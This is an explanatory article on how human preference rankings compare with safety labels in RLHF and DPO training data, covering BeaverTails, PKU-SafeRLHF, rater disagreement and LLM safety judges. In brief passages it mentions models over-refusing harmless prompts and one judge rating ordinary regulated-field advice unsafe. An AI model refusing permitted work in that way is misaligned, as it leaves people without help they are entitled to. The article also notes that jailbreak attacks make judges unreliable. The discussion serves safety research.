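# Agreement between human preference rankings and safety judgements in preference-based training

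## What are preference rankings and safety judgements?

Preference-based training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using human comparisons. A developer takes a model that can already answer questions, collects two of its answers to the same prompt, and asks a person which one is better. The developer then uses thousands of these choices to train the model towards the kind of answer that people pick. Developers favour comparisons because people find them easier than grades. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but may confidently choose the more accurate or the safer of two answers.

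A safety judgement concerns the harm an answer could do. The answer people prefer is often also the safe one, and in those cases training on preferences also trains for safety. But *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that preferred answers are not always safe. How often the two judgements differ depends a good deal on exactly what the developer asked the raters.

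### What raters judge

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. Answer A is a refusal, while answer B begins to explain how. A developer can ask people to judge these answers in three ways.

The simplest method is to ask a rater which answer is better overall. In this example, the rater picks the refusal. The rater has weighed usefulness against harm, but the recorded choice doesn't show how.

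The developer can instead ask for two separate rankings. A *helpfulness preference* orders the answers by how well they serve the request, ignoring safety. A *harmlessness ranking* orders them from least to most harmful. Answer B ranks higher on helpfulness because it does what the user asked and is better structured, but answer A ranks higher on harmlessness.

The developer can also ask whether each answer is safe on its own, without comparing it to another. The yes-or-no judgement is called a *safety label*. Here, answer A is safe and answer B is unsafe. Dai and colleagues list fourteen categories of harm and count an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Raters judge the question and answer together, so refusing a harmful request counts as safe.

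"Helpful" has a narrower meaning in this work than in ordinary speech. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) told raters to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness and consider only whether the answer would "get the job done". Dai and colleagues follow the same annotation scheme. If a user asks for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranks higher. When ranking harmlessness, raters may not place an unsafe answer ahead of a safe one. They must also distinguish among safe answers, so a refusal that adds advice or legal facts ranks above a bare refusal. A harmlessness ranking can therefore contradict the safety labels only if a rater makes a mistake, but a helpfulness ranking can contradict them even when raters follow the guidelines.

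In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected all of these judgements in one dataset, including an overall preference for which raters weighed helpfulness against harm from scratch. Two of their published cases show how the judgements can differ. In the first, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Raters preferred the second answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they do not always find the compliant answer more helpful, even when the request is criminal. In the second case, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers comply. Both are labelled "unsafe" at the highest of three severity levels, but raters still found one more helpful and the other less harmful.

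### Why a ranking has no zero point

A ranking of two answers always has a winner, even if both are bad, and it doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. In the database case, the answer that ranks higher for harmlessness is still unsafe. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines require raters to choose even when both answers have the same severity level, unless the content is nearly identical.

Treating the preferred answer as safe can be a serious mistake. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the results of checking two public datasets with the language model GPT-4o-mini as a filter. In 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where "chosen" meant the safer of the two answers, the model classified 82.2% of chosen answers as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons released by Anthropic, it classified only 6.6% of chosen answers as unsafe, but it also classified 87.2% of *rejected*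 answers as safe, including a refusal to disclose a senator's home address. A stricter or more lenient judge would change these percentages, but hardly by enough to close the gap between the datasets.

Raters can also be asked how strongly they prefer one answer to another. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models from Meta, raters said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or only negligibly better than the alternative. These ratings measure the gap between two answers, but not how good or safe either one is on its own, so an answer rated significantly better could still be unsafe.

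*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gives preference scores a zero point by letting the rater reject every candidate. The method fixes that option's score at zero, so a positive score means an answer is good enough to accept. Acceptable is not quite the same as safe, and the paper assumes that a rater's tolerance varies from prompt to prompt. Safety labels are a more direct way to record whether an answer is safe.

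Dai and colleagues tested how much a model can learn about safety without safety labels by training a scoring model on harmlessness rankings alone. On held-out data, it correctly predicted 69.5% of the rankings but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Their cost model, which learns from both rankings and labels and uses zero as the threshold between safe and unsafe, got 95.6% of the labels right in the first round of data.

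### The four kinds of pair

A *preference pair* consists of two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and the other dispreferred. *BSO* (2026), like Kim and colleagues, gives each answer in a pair a safety label, which raters assign independently of the preference. Every pair then belongs to one of four kinds, which the serial-killer question can illustrate. The lower two rows use the two answers by Dai and colleagues, and the upper two rows are invented.

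| Kind of pair | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | A refusal that suggests where to find help | A bare refusal |
| Both unsafe | Detailed instructions | Vague instructions |
| Mixed, safe answer preferred | A refusal | Instructions |
| Mixed, unsafe answer preferred | Instructions | A refusal |

A *mixed pair* has one safe and one unsafe answer, and a *conflicting pair* is a mixed pair in which the unsafe answer is preferred. Whether a mixed pair conflicts can depend on the ranking criterion, because people may prefer the unsafe answer when they rank by helpfulness but the safe one when they rank overall.

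Some datasets contain no conflicting pairs by design. The safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from NVIDIA, pairs each harmful prompt with a safe answer as the winner and an unsafe answer as the loser. For harmless prompts, the loser is an over-refusal, in which the model declined the request as if it were harmful. A moderation classifier and a set of filters sorted these answers, so the pairs are useful for training but don't show which answers people would have picked.

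### From choices to scores

To train on preference pairs, a developer needs a link between choices and numbers. Nearly all of the methods use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

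The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, the odds are four to one and the first answer wins 80% of the time. Doubling that gap raises the odds to sixteen to one, a win rate of 94%.

A *reward model* is a language model adapted to output such a score. Its training loss on a preference pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is its score for the preferred answer and $r_l$ its score for the other. The loss is 0.22 if the preferred answer scores 1.386 higher than the other, and 1.61 if it scores 1.386 lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

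The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so rewards of 1.386 and 0 give the same 80% probability as rewards of 101.386 and 100, or of −98.614 and −100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the preference probabilities, even if the amount differs from one prompt to the next. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and a reward of 3 does not mean that an answer is good, let alone safe. A refusal on one prompt may score below dangerous instructions on another without any error that the reward model's training could detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy learned from comparisons, and adds that people use the Bradley–Terry formula because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures everything that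 influences a rater's choice.

### The RLHF objective

The model in training is called the *policy*, written $\pi$. For a given prompt it is a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, is in practice the model that came out of ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

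$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers over many prompts. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and a policy optimized for reward without a penalty may collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer.

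The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and their rewards differ by 1.386. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 94% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 67% with $\beta = 2$.

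Safety can affect the objective only through the reward $r$. If raters ranked the two serial-killer answers by helpfulness, and four in five picked the instructions, then the policy with $\beta = 1$ in this example would give the instructions four times in five. Adding the same constant to both rewards would not change this, because the constant cancels against $Z(x)$.

### The DPO loss

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a costly round of reinforcement learning. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

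$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, since it involves a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so it drops out. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

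Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. For any answer $y$, the ratio $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares the policy with the reference model. It is 2 if training has doubled the probability of that answer and ½ if training has halved it. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the dispreferred one, then with $\beta = 1$ the difference in the brackets is again 1.386 and the loss falls to 0.22. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the dispreferred answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

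DPO applies this loss in the same way to all four kinds of pair. On a conflicting pair, it raises the probability of the unsafe answer relative to that of the safe one. On a pair of two unsafe answers, it can reduce the loss by moving probability from one to the other.

### Measuring agreement

Once every pair of answers has a preference and two safety labels, there are several ways to measure how well the preferences and labels agree, and these can give very different figures for the same data. For example, in an invented set of 100 pairs, both answers are safe in 40 pairs and both are unsafe in 35. In the other 25, one answer is safe and the other is unsafe, and raters preferred the safe answer in 15 of them and the unsafe answer in 10.

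| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs in which the safe answer wins | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| All pairs in which the preference contradicts safety | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| All pairs in which the labels tie, so that the preference carries no safety information | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| All pairs in which the preferred answer is no safer than the other | 85 of 100 | 85% |
| All pairs in which the preferred answer is unsafe | 45 of 100 | 45% |

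A writer could reassure readers by reporting that preferences contradict safety in only 10% of pairs, or report just as truthfully that the preferred answer is no safer than the other in 85%. The 10% is only slightly better than chance, since raters who tossed a coin would pick the unsafe answer in half of the 25 mixed pairs, or 12.5% of all pairs. This is easier to see from the share of mixed pairs in which the safe answer wins, because the chance level for that measure is always 50%. However, that share is calculated from few pairs, and with only 25, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

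*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of votes by clinicians, names two of these counts. The Safety Contradiction Rate is the share of votes in which the chosen answer is strictly worse on safety. The Safety Non-Informativeness Rate is the share in which the chosen answer is no better on safety, so it includes both contradictions and ties. The clinicians scored answers on a rubric instead of labelling them safe or unsafe, and a finer scale tends to produce fewer ties, so rates from the two kinds of data are not directly comparable. A harmlessness ranking leaves almost no ties. The two database answers tie on their safety labels, but they count as a disagreement when a harmlessness ranking is compared with a helpfulness preference.

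Rates measured over all pairs also depend on the model that wrote the answers. Dai and colleagues collected pairs in three rounds, each time from their latest model and with a somewhat different mix of prompts. In the first round, both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of 31,335 pairs, or 44%. In the third, after two rounds of safety training, both were unsafe in 1,973 of 33,300, or 6%, and the share of mixed pairs had fallen from 15% to 11%. Fewer mixed pairs mean fewer chances for contradiction, so a contradiction rate can fall even if raters choose exactly as before.

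Selection by the developer can have an even larger effect. In the safety data for *Llama 2*, the safe answer was preferred to an unsafe one in 18% of pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta included no pairs in which an unsafe answer was preferred to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer. By the measures above, the safe answer is preferred in 100% of the mixed pairs and no preference contradicts safety, yet 82% of the pairs are ties on safety and 35% of the preferred answers are unsafe. The 100% results from Meta's selection, so it is not evidence that its raters preferred safe answers.

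## How far do raters agree about what is safe?

Raters do not always agree on whether an answer is safe, and they agree less often on which of two answers is better. Both kinds of disagreement affect any comparison of preferences with safety labels. Some pairs will appear to show a conflict between preference and safety only because of which rater supplied the label.

### Agreement between crowdworkers

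In BeaverTails (2023), Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings. An average of 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each answer in the larger version of the dataset.

These figures overstate how far raters agree, because two people choosing between two options will often agree by chance. The BeaverTails crowdworkers labelled 44.64% of answers safe and 55.36% unsafe. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "safe" 19.9% of the time and "unsafe" 30.6% of the time, so they would agree on about half of all answers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

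| Judgement | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label | 81.68% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| Helpfulness preference | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Harmlessness ranking | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |

The agreement expected by chance depends on how evenly the labels split between safe and unsafe. If 95% of labels had been safe, two raters labelling at random in that proportion would have agreed 90.5% of the time, so an agreement rate of 81.68% would have been below chance.

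Raters agree fairly well on whether an answer is safe but hardly at all on which of two answers is less harmful. Ranking is often harder because most pairs in this kind of data contain two safe answers or two unsafe ones, so the rater has to find a difference in degree. Low agreement on the rankings therefore doesn't mean that raters can't tell a refusal from a set of harmful instructions.

Disagreement between raters also limits how closely their judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can match. If every pair has a correct order for helpfulness, and each rater independently finds it with the same probability, agreement of 62.39% implies that a single rater is right about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 73% for harmlessness. Even if the more helpful answer were always the less harmful one, one rater's helpfulness preference and another rater's harmlessness ranking would match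 in only about 62% of pairs. The mismatches in the remaining pairs would come from rater error rather than from conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The BeaverTails rates come from a carefully selected group of about 70 crowdworkers. They had passed a test that required them to match the research team's answers at least 90% of the time, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their cultural backgrounds were similar. Even so, the team rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks. The crowdworkers and the team disagreed about whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The team then split the task, having crowdworkers check each answer against fourteen categories of harm before ranking it, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between the crowdworkers and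 the team rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, the 2024 successor, Ji and colleagues combined human and AI labelling, which they say made the labels more consistent. Annotators still differed in the harm categories they assigned.

### Differences between groups of raters

Larger and more varied groups of raters disagree more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Every rater in a US pool judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept 104 after removing those who rushed or gave every conversation the same label. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of sixteen questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations.

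A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority view in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. Careless mistakes are unlikely to be so one-sided, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard. The majority rule probably widened the gap, since it marks a conversation as safe even when 40% of raters call it unsafe.

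Later studies have measured how ratings vary with who the rater is. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) examined AI-generated images and asked separately about harm to the rater and harm to others. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 for harm to self and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. These effects are statistically reliable but too small to reliably predict how a particular person will rate a particular image.

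Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, compared how much raters and prompts influence harm ratings. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and chose most of the prompts because they were borderline. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved children or crime, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Traits of the rater explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale. One example was a question about what the academic literature records on self-harm, which either a researcher or someone at risk might ask.

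Raters can give different scores even when they agree about how harmful something is. One person may give a 4 to everything they find troubling, while another saves the 4 for the worst cases. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate how raters use the scale from how they perceive harm. The method compares the scores of each rater or group with a yes-or-no reference, taken either from trained raters or from the rest of the crowd. It tests first whether items with higher scores are more often unsafe according to the reference, and second whether the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. Someone who uses only the two ends of the scale can do well on the second test and badly on the first. A yes-or-no safety label doesn't record degrees of harm, and two raters who see the same degree of harm may still label it differently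 if they have different thresholds for calling something unsafe.

### How well AI judges match people

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to decide whether an answer is safe. In an early test reported in BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues gave 140 harmful prompts to four models and compared how their own annotators, GPT-4, and a moderation model trained on the BeaverTails dataset labelled the answers. Agreement was high, and GPT-4 matched the annotators more closely than the moderation model did. The evaluators agreed most about the two models that gave mostly safe answers. Ji and colleagues concluded that the evaluators share a view of what is safe and differ slightly over what is unsafe. However, agreement would rise anyway when nearly every answer gets the same label.

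A classifier's accuracy also depends on whose definition of harm it has learned. On the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, a moderation model trained on that dataset was 93% accurate, while OpenAI's Moderation API was 53% accurate. Of the answers the OpenAI system flagged, 96% were labelled unsafe, but it flagged only 5% of all the answers labelled unsafe. Its categories covered fewer kinds of harm and left out most of what the dataset counted as unsafe.

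In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven language models to pick the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs, or call a tie. Each model agreed with the human verdict on between 62% and 71% of all pairs, but on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. Agreement was highest on child sexual abuse material, where the best model reached 78%, but two human specialists agreed with each other on 97% of those pairs.

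Some of the errors came from wording that has nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of an answer and had each model compare the new version with the original. The rest of the text was identical, so the two versions were equally safe and the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology, by a margin of 97 percentage points. Refusals often begin with an apology, and the model had apparently learned to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

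The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran the same test. A jury of three models with opposite biases was steadier than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts.

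Those models date from late 2023 and 2024, but newer judges also disagree on some kinds of material. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges. For requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, the judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time in English, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, with a corrected agreement of −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the others mostly accepted it.

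The same study shows that raw agreement can be misleading. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice into five other languages, Command A gave the same safety verdict 98.67% of the time, but its corrected agreement was only 0.09. It called nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched whether or not it had noticed any danger. Corrected measures also become unstable when one label dominates, so the data contain almost no evidence about whether the model was consistent. Some inconsistencies were clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, labelled the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe although it lacked the same warning.

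Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that giving the judge a written definition of safety does little to fix such differences. They tested thirteen models, mostly on whether users' requests were safe, and the models were about as accurate with a definition as without one. They then changed the definition. One version allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any sexual content, and another treated every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

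The judges could follow the instructions better than this suggests. When Alloula and colleagues kept the rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. The word "safe" seems to make a model apply the boundary from its own safety training. A developer who uses such a judge to label preference pairs is therefore likely to get labels based largely on another company's idea of safety.

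Judges also do worse on material unlike the examples used to check them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that their agreement with human labels fell to near chance on answers produced by attacks designed to break a model's safeguards.

### Noise or a difference in values

One could treat all this disagreement as noise. Raters get tired, misread answers and misunderstand guidelines, and the remedy is then to write clearer guidelines and take a majority vote. Under the simple model used above, a BeaverTails crowdworker gives the correct safety label about 90% of the time, and a majority of three independent crowdworkers does so about 97% of the time. On this reading, a single label can serve as ground truth if enough raters agree on it.

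Noise of this size still matters when the labels are compared with preferences. If each label has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, two safe answers will be mislabelled as a mixed pair 18% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels for each answer reduces this to about 5%. Raters have no safety reason to favour either answer in these pairs, so their choices will split roughly evenly and pull the share of wins for the safe answer towards 50%.

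Aroyo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, attribute much of the disagreement instead to differences in people's values or tolerance for risk. If they are right, adding more raters will not make the label more accurate. The majority vote will reflect the view of the largest group, and recruiting different raters could reverse it. A safety label would then be correct only relative to a particular group or written policy.

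There is evidence that disagreement between raters reflects both errors and sincere differences. The 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed were a source of noise, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate errors from sincere differences among the rest. But noise should be impossible to predict, and Li and colleagues could partly predict individual ratings. After GPT-4.1 had seen 100 ratings from one person, its predictions of that person's ratings for new prompts were off by about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 points after it had seen the whole group's average ratings. Some of that gain may reflect how people use the scale, since a person who always gives high scores is easy to predict. The rise in agreement at BeaverTails fits either explanation, because training may have cleared up misunderstandings or taught the crowdworkers to apply the research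 team's views instead of their own.

A developer can reasonably choose one standard and train raters to apply it, as long as people understand the label as a record of that standard. Mishra and colleagues distinguish between trained raters, who apply a prescribed rule, and crowd raters, who report their own perceptions. Many comparisons of preference with safety mix the two, taking preferences from users and safety labels from trained raters or an AI judge. Part of any conflict in these comparisons will come from the two groups having different thresholds for what counts as safe, as the experts and the crowd did in DICES.

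## In data labelled for both, how often is the preferred answer unsafe?

In datasets built by researchers at Peking University, the same annotation team supplied both the safety labels and the rankings, which avoids mixing two groups' standards. In the first round of data for Safe RLHF, the answer ranked as less harmful was unsafe in 44% of pairs, and the answer ranked as more helpful was unsafe in between 44% and 59%. The second figure is a range because none of the papers on these datasets includes a count of conflicting pairs.

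### How the researchers built the datasets

Ji and colleagues started BeaverTails with more than 28,000 red-team prompts, which are questions written to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. Many were the opening questions of conversations released by Anthropic. Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, answered each question several times. The first release has 30,207 answers to 7,774 prompts, and 57% of the answers are unsafe. The larger release has 99,734 distinct answers to 16,851 prompts, and annotators compared 361,903 pairs of answers.

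The safety labels came first, and annotators could see them when they made the two rankings. If an annotator thought a label was wrong, they could flag it for the research team to correct.

PKU-SafeRLHF has 265,000 labelled answers to 44,600 prompts, and 166,800 compared pairs. Language models wrote 78% of the prompts. Ji and colleagues gave a model the safety guidelines for one category of harm, with some examples, and told it to write three questions that broke them, ranging from mildly to severely harmful. They expanded the list of harm categories from fourteen to nineteen, which include cybercrime, human trafficking and environmental damage.

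Each unsafe answer is also classed as minor, moderate or severe. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires the authorities or a professional to intervene, while severe harm threatens whole groups and requires a national or international response. In the 2025 version of the paper, Ji and colleagues classed 13.5% of the unsafe answers as minor, 72.5% as moderate and 14% as severe.

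The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF came from three Alpaca models with seven or eight billion parameters each. To make a pair, the researchers generated one answer and then ten candidates for the other. They kept the three candidates least similar to the first answer, removed any garbled text and picked one of the rest at random. Answers chosen for being different are probably more likely to differ in safety too, so this dataset may contain more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer than random sampling would produce.

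### Agreement imposed by the guidelines

The harmlessness rankings and safety labels in BeaverTails are not independent measurements, because annotators may not rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. Near-total agreement between them in pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer would only show that annotators had followed the instructions.

The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines don't include this rule, but the annotators again saw the safety labels before they ranked the answers, so the result is probably similar. The harmlessness ranking adds information mainly when both answers are safe or both are unsafe.

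The rule also makes it possible to calculate how often the less harmful answer is unsafe, because this happens only when both answers are unsafe. Across a whole dataset, the less harmful answers therefore can't be unsafe more often than answers in general.

This casts doubt on the earlier finding that 82.2% of the "chosen" answers in a large sample from PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. That figure came from GPT-4o-mini, whereas the dataset's own labels mark only about half of all answers as unsafe. Unless the sample was unusual, GPT-4o-mini must have applied a stricter standard than the annotators.

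### Pairs by safety type

Dai and colleagues sorted the pairs from each of their three rounds by the safety labels of the two answers. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Mixed | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Both unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Mixed pairs as a share of all pairs | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.1% |
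| Less harmful answer is unsafe | 43.7% | 20.8% | 5.9% |
| More helpful answer is unsafe | 43.7–59.1% | 20.8–38.5% | 5.9–17.0% |

The share of mixed pairs is an upper limit on the share of conflicting ones. Even if annotators had found the unsafe answer more helpful in every mixed pair of the third round, only 11.1% of all pairs would conflict. The bottom row of the table is based on the same reasoning, since the more helpful answer is always unsafe when both answers are, and may be unsafe in a mixed pair.

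In the first round, most of the unsafe preferred answers came from pairs in which both answers were unsafe, so even an annotator who cared only about safety would have had to prefer an unsafe one. There were 13,687 such pairs, nearly three times the number of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

Mixed pairs, with one safe and one unsafe answer, are surprisingly rare. Just over half of the answers in the first round's pairs were unsafe. If safety had varied at random between answers, about 50% of the pairs would have been mixed, but only 15.4% were. Whether an answer was unsafe must have depended largely on the prompt. Some prompts, including the 27% unrelated to safety, nearly always drew a safe answer, while others nearly always drew an unsafe one.

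The researchers also changed the prompts from round to round. Safety-related prompts that the model did not yet handle well made up 66% of the total in the first round and 17% in the third. From the second round onwards, they added prompts they wrote to attack the latest model. The changes in the table therefore reflect both a safer model and a different set of prompts.

The counts are also less precise than their size suggests, because the same unsafe answer can be counted several times. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers to each prompt and paired them in every possible way. Six answers make fifteen pairs, and if only one of the six is unsafe, five of those pairs are mixed.

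Labelling errors also create false mixed pairs, in which both answers are really safe or both are really unsafe. If 3% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, about half of the mixed pairs in the third round would be false. The one-in-ten error rate estimated earlier for a single BeaverTails crowdworker would produce more mixed pairs than the third round contains, so the labels in that round must be more accurate than that, or the errors must tend to affect both answers to a prompt together. Dai and colleagues checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked.

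### How often the unsafe answer is the more helpful one

Narrowing the range in the table requires knowing how often the unsafe answer wins a mixed pair on helpfulness. SafeDPO, a training method from Kim and colleagues, finds and reverses every conflicting pair. They applied it to a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs but don't report how many they reversed. The data are public, so anyone could count the conflicting pairs with a few lines of code.

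The papers don't give a correlation between the two rankings either. The nearest evidence is a chart in the BeaverTails paper. Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness preferences and compared its scores for held-out safe and unsafe answers. They found the scores "not significantly correlated" with the safety labels. If helpfulness is unrelated to safety within pairs, the unsafe answer should be preferred in about half of the mixed pairs. Conflicting pairs would then make up roughly 8% of all pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF, 9% in the second and 6% in the third.

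These are rough guesses. The reward model predicted only 78% of the annotators' choices correctly, and its scores can't be compared directly across prompts. Annotators could therefore have preferred the unsafe answer in most pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, or in few of them, without this showing in a plot that combines the scores for all prompts.

Other evidence suggests that the result depends on how annotators understand "helpful". Kim and colleagues give the example of a frustrated user who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One answer suggests ways to do it, while the other recommends breathing exercises and talking to someone. Kim and colleagues say that the dataset's annotators often labelled answers like the second as both safe and helpful, and rated answers like the first as less helpful, so the two judgements agree in those cases.

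For their own evaluation, Kim and colleagues told five annotators to take the request literally and mark the instructions for abuse as helpful and harmful, and the kinder answer as unhelpful and harmless. The annotators judged two answers from each model to each of 100 questions from the dataset.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Answers judged helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
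| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

Given both percentages in the top row, at least 44% of the reference model's answers must have been both helpful and unsafe. By the same arithmetic, at least 44% of SafeDPO's answers were safe but unhelpful. If annotators applied this literal definition to mixed pairs, they would probably prefer the unsafe answer in well over half of them.

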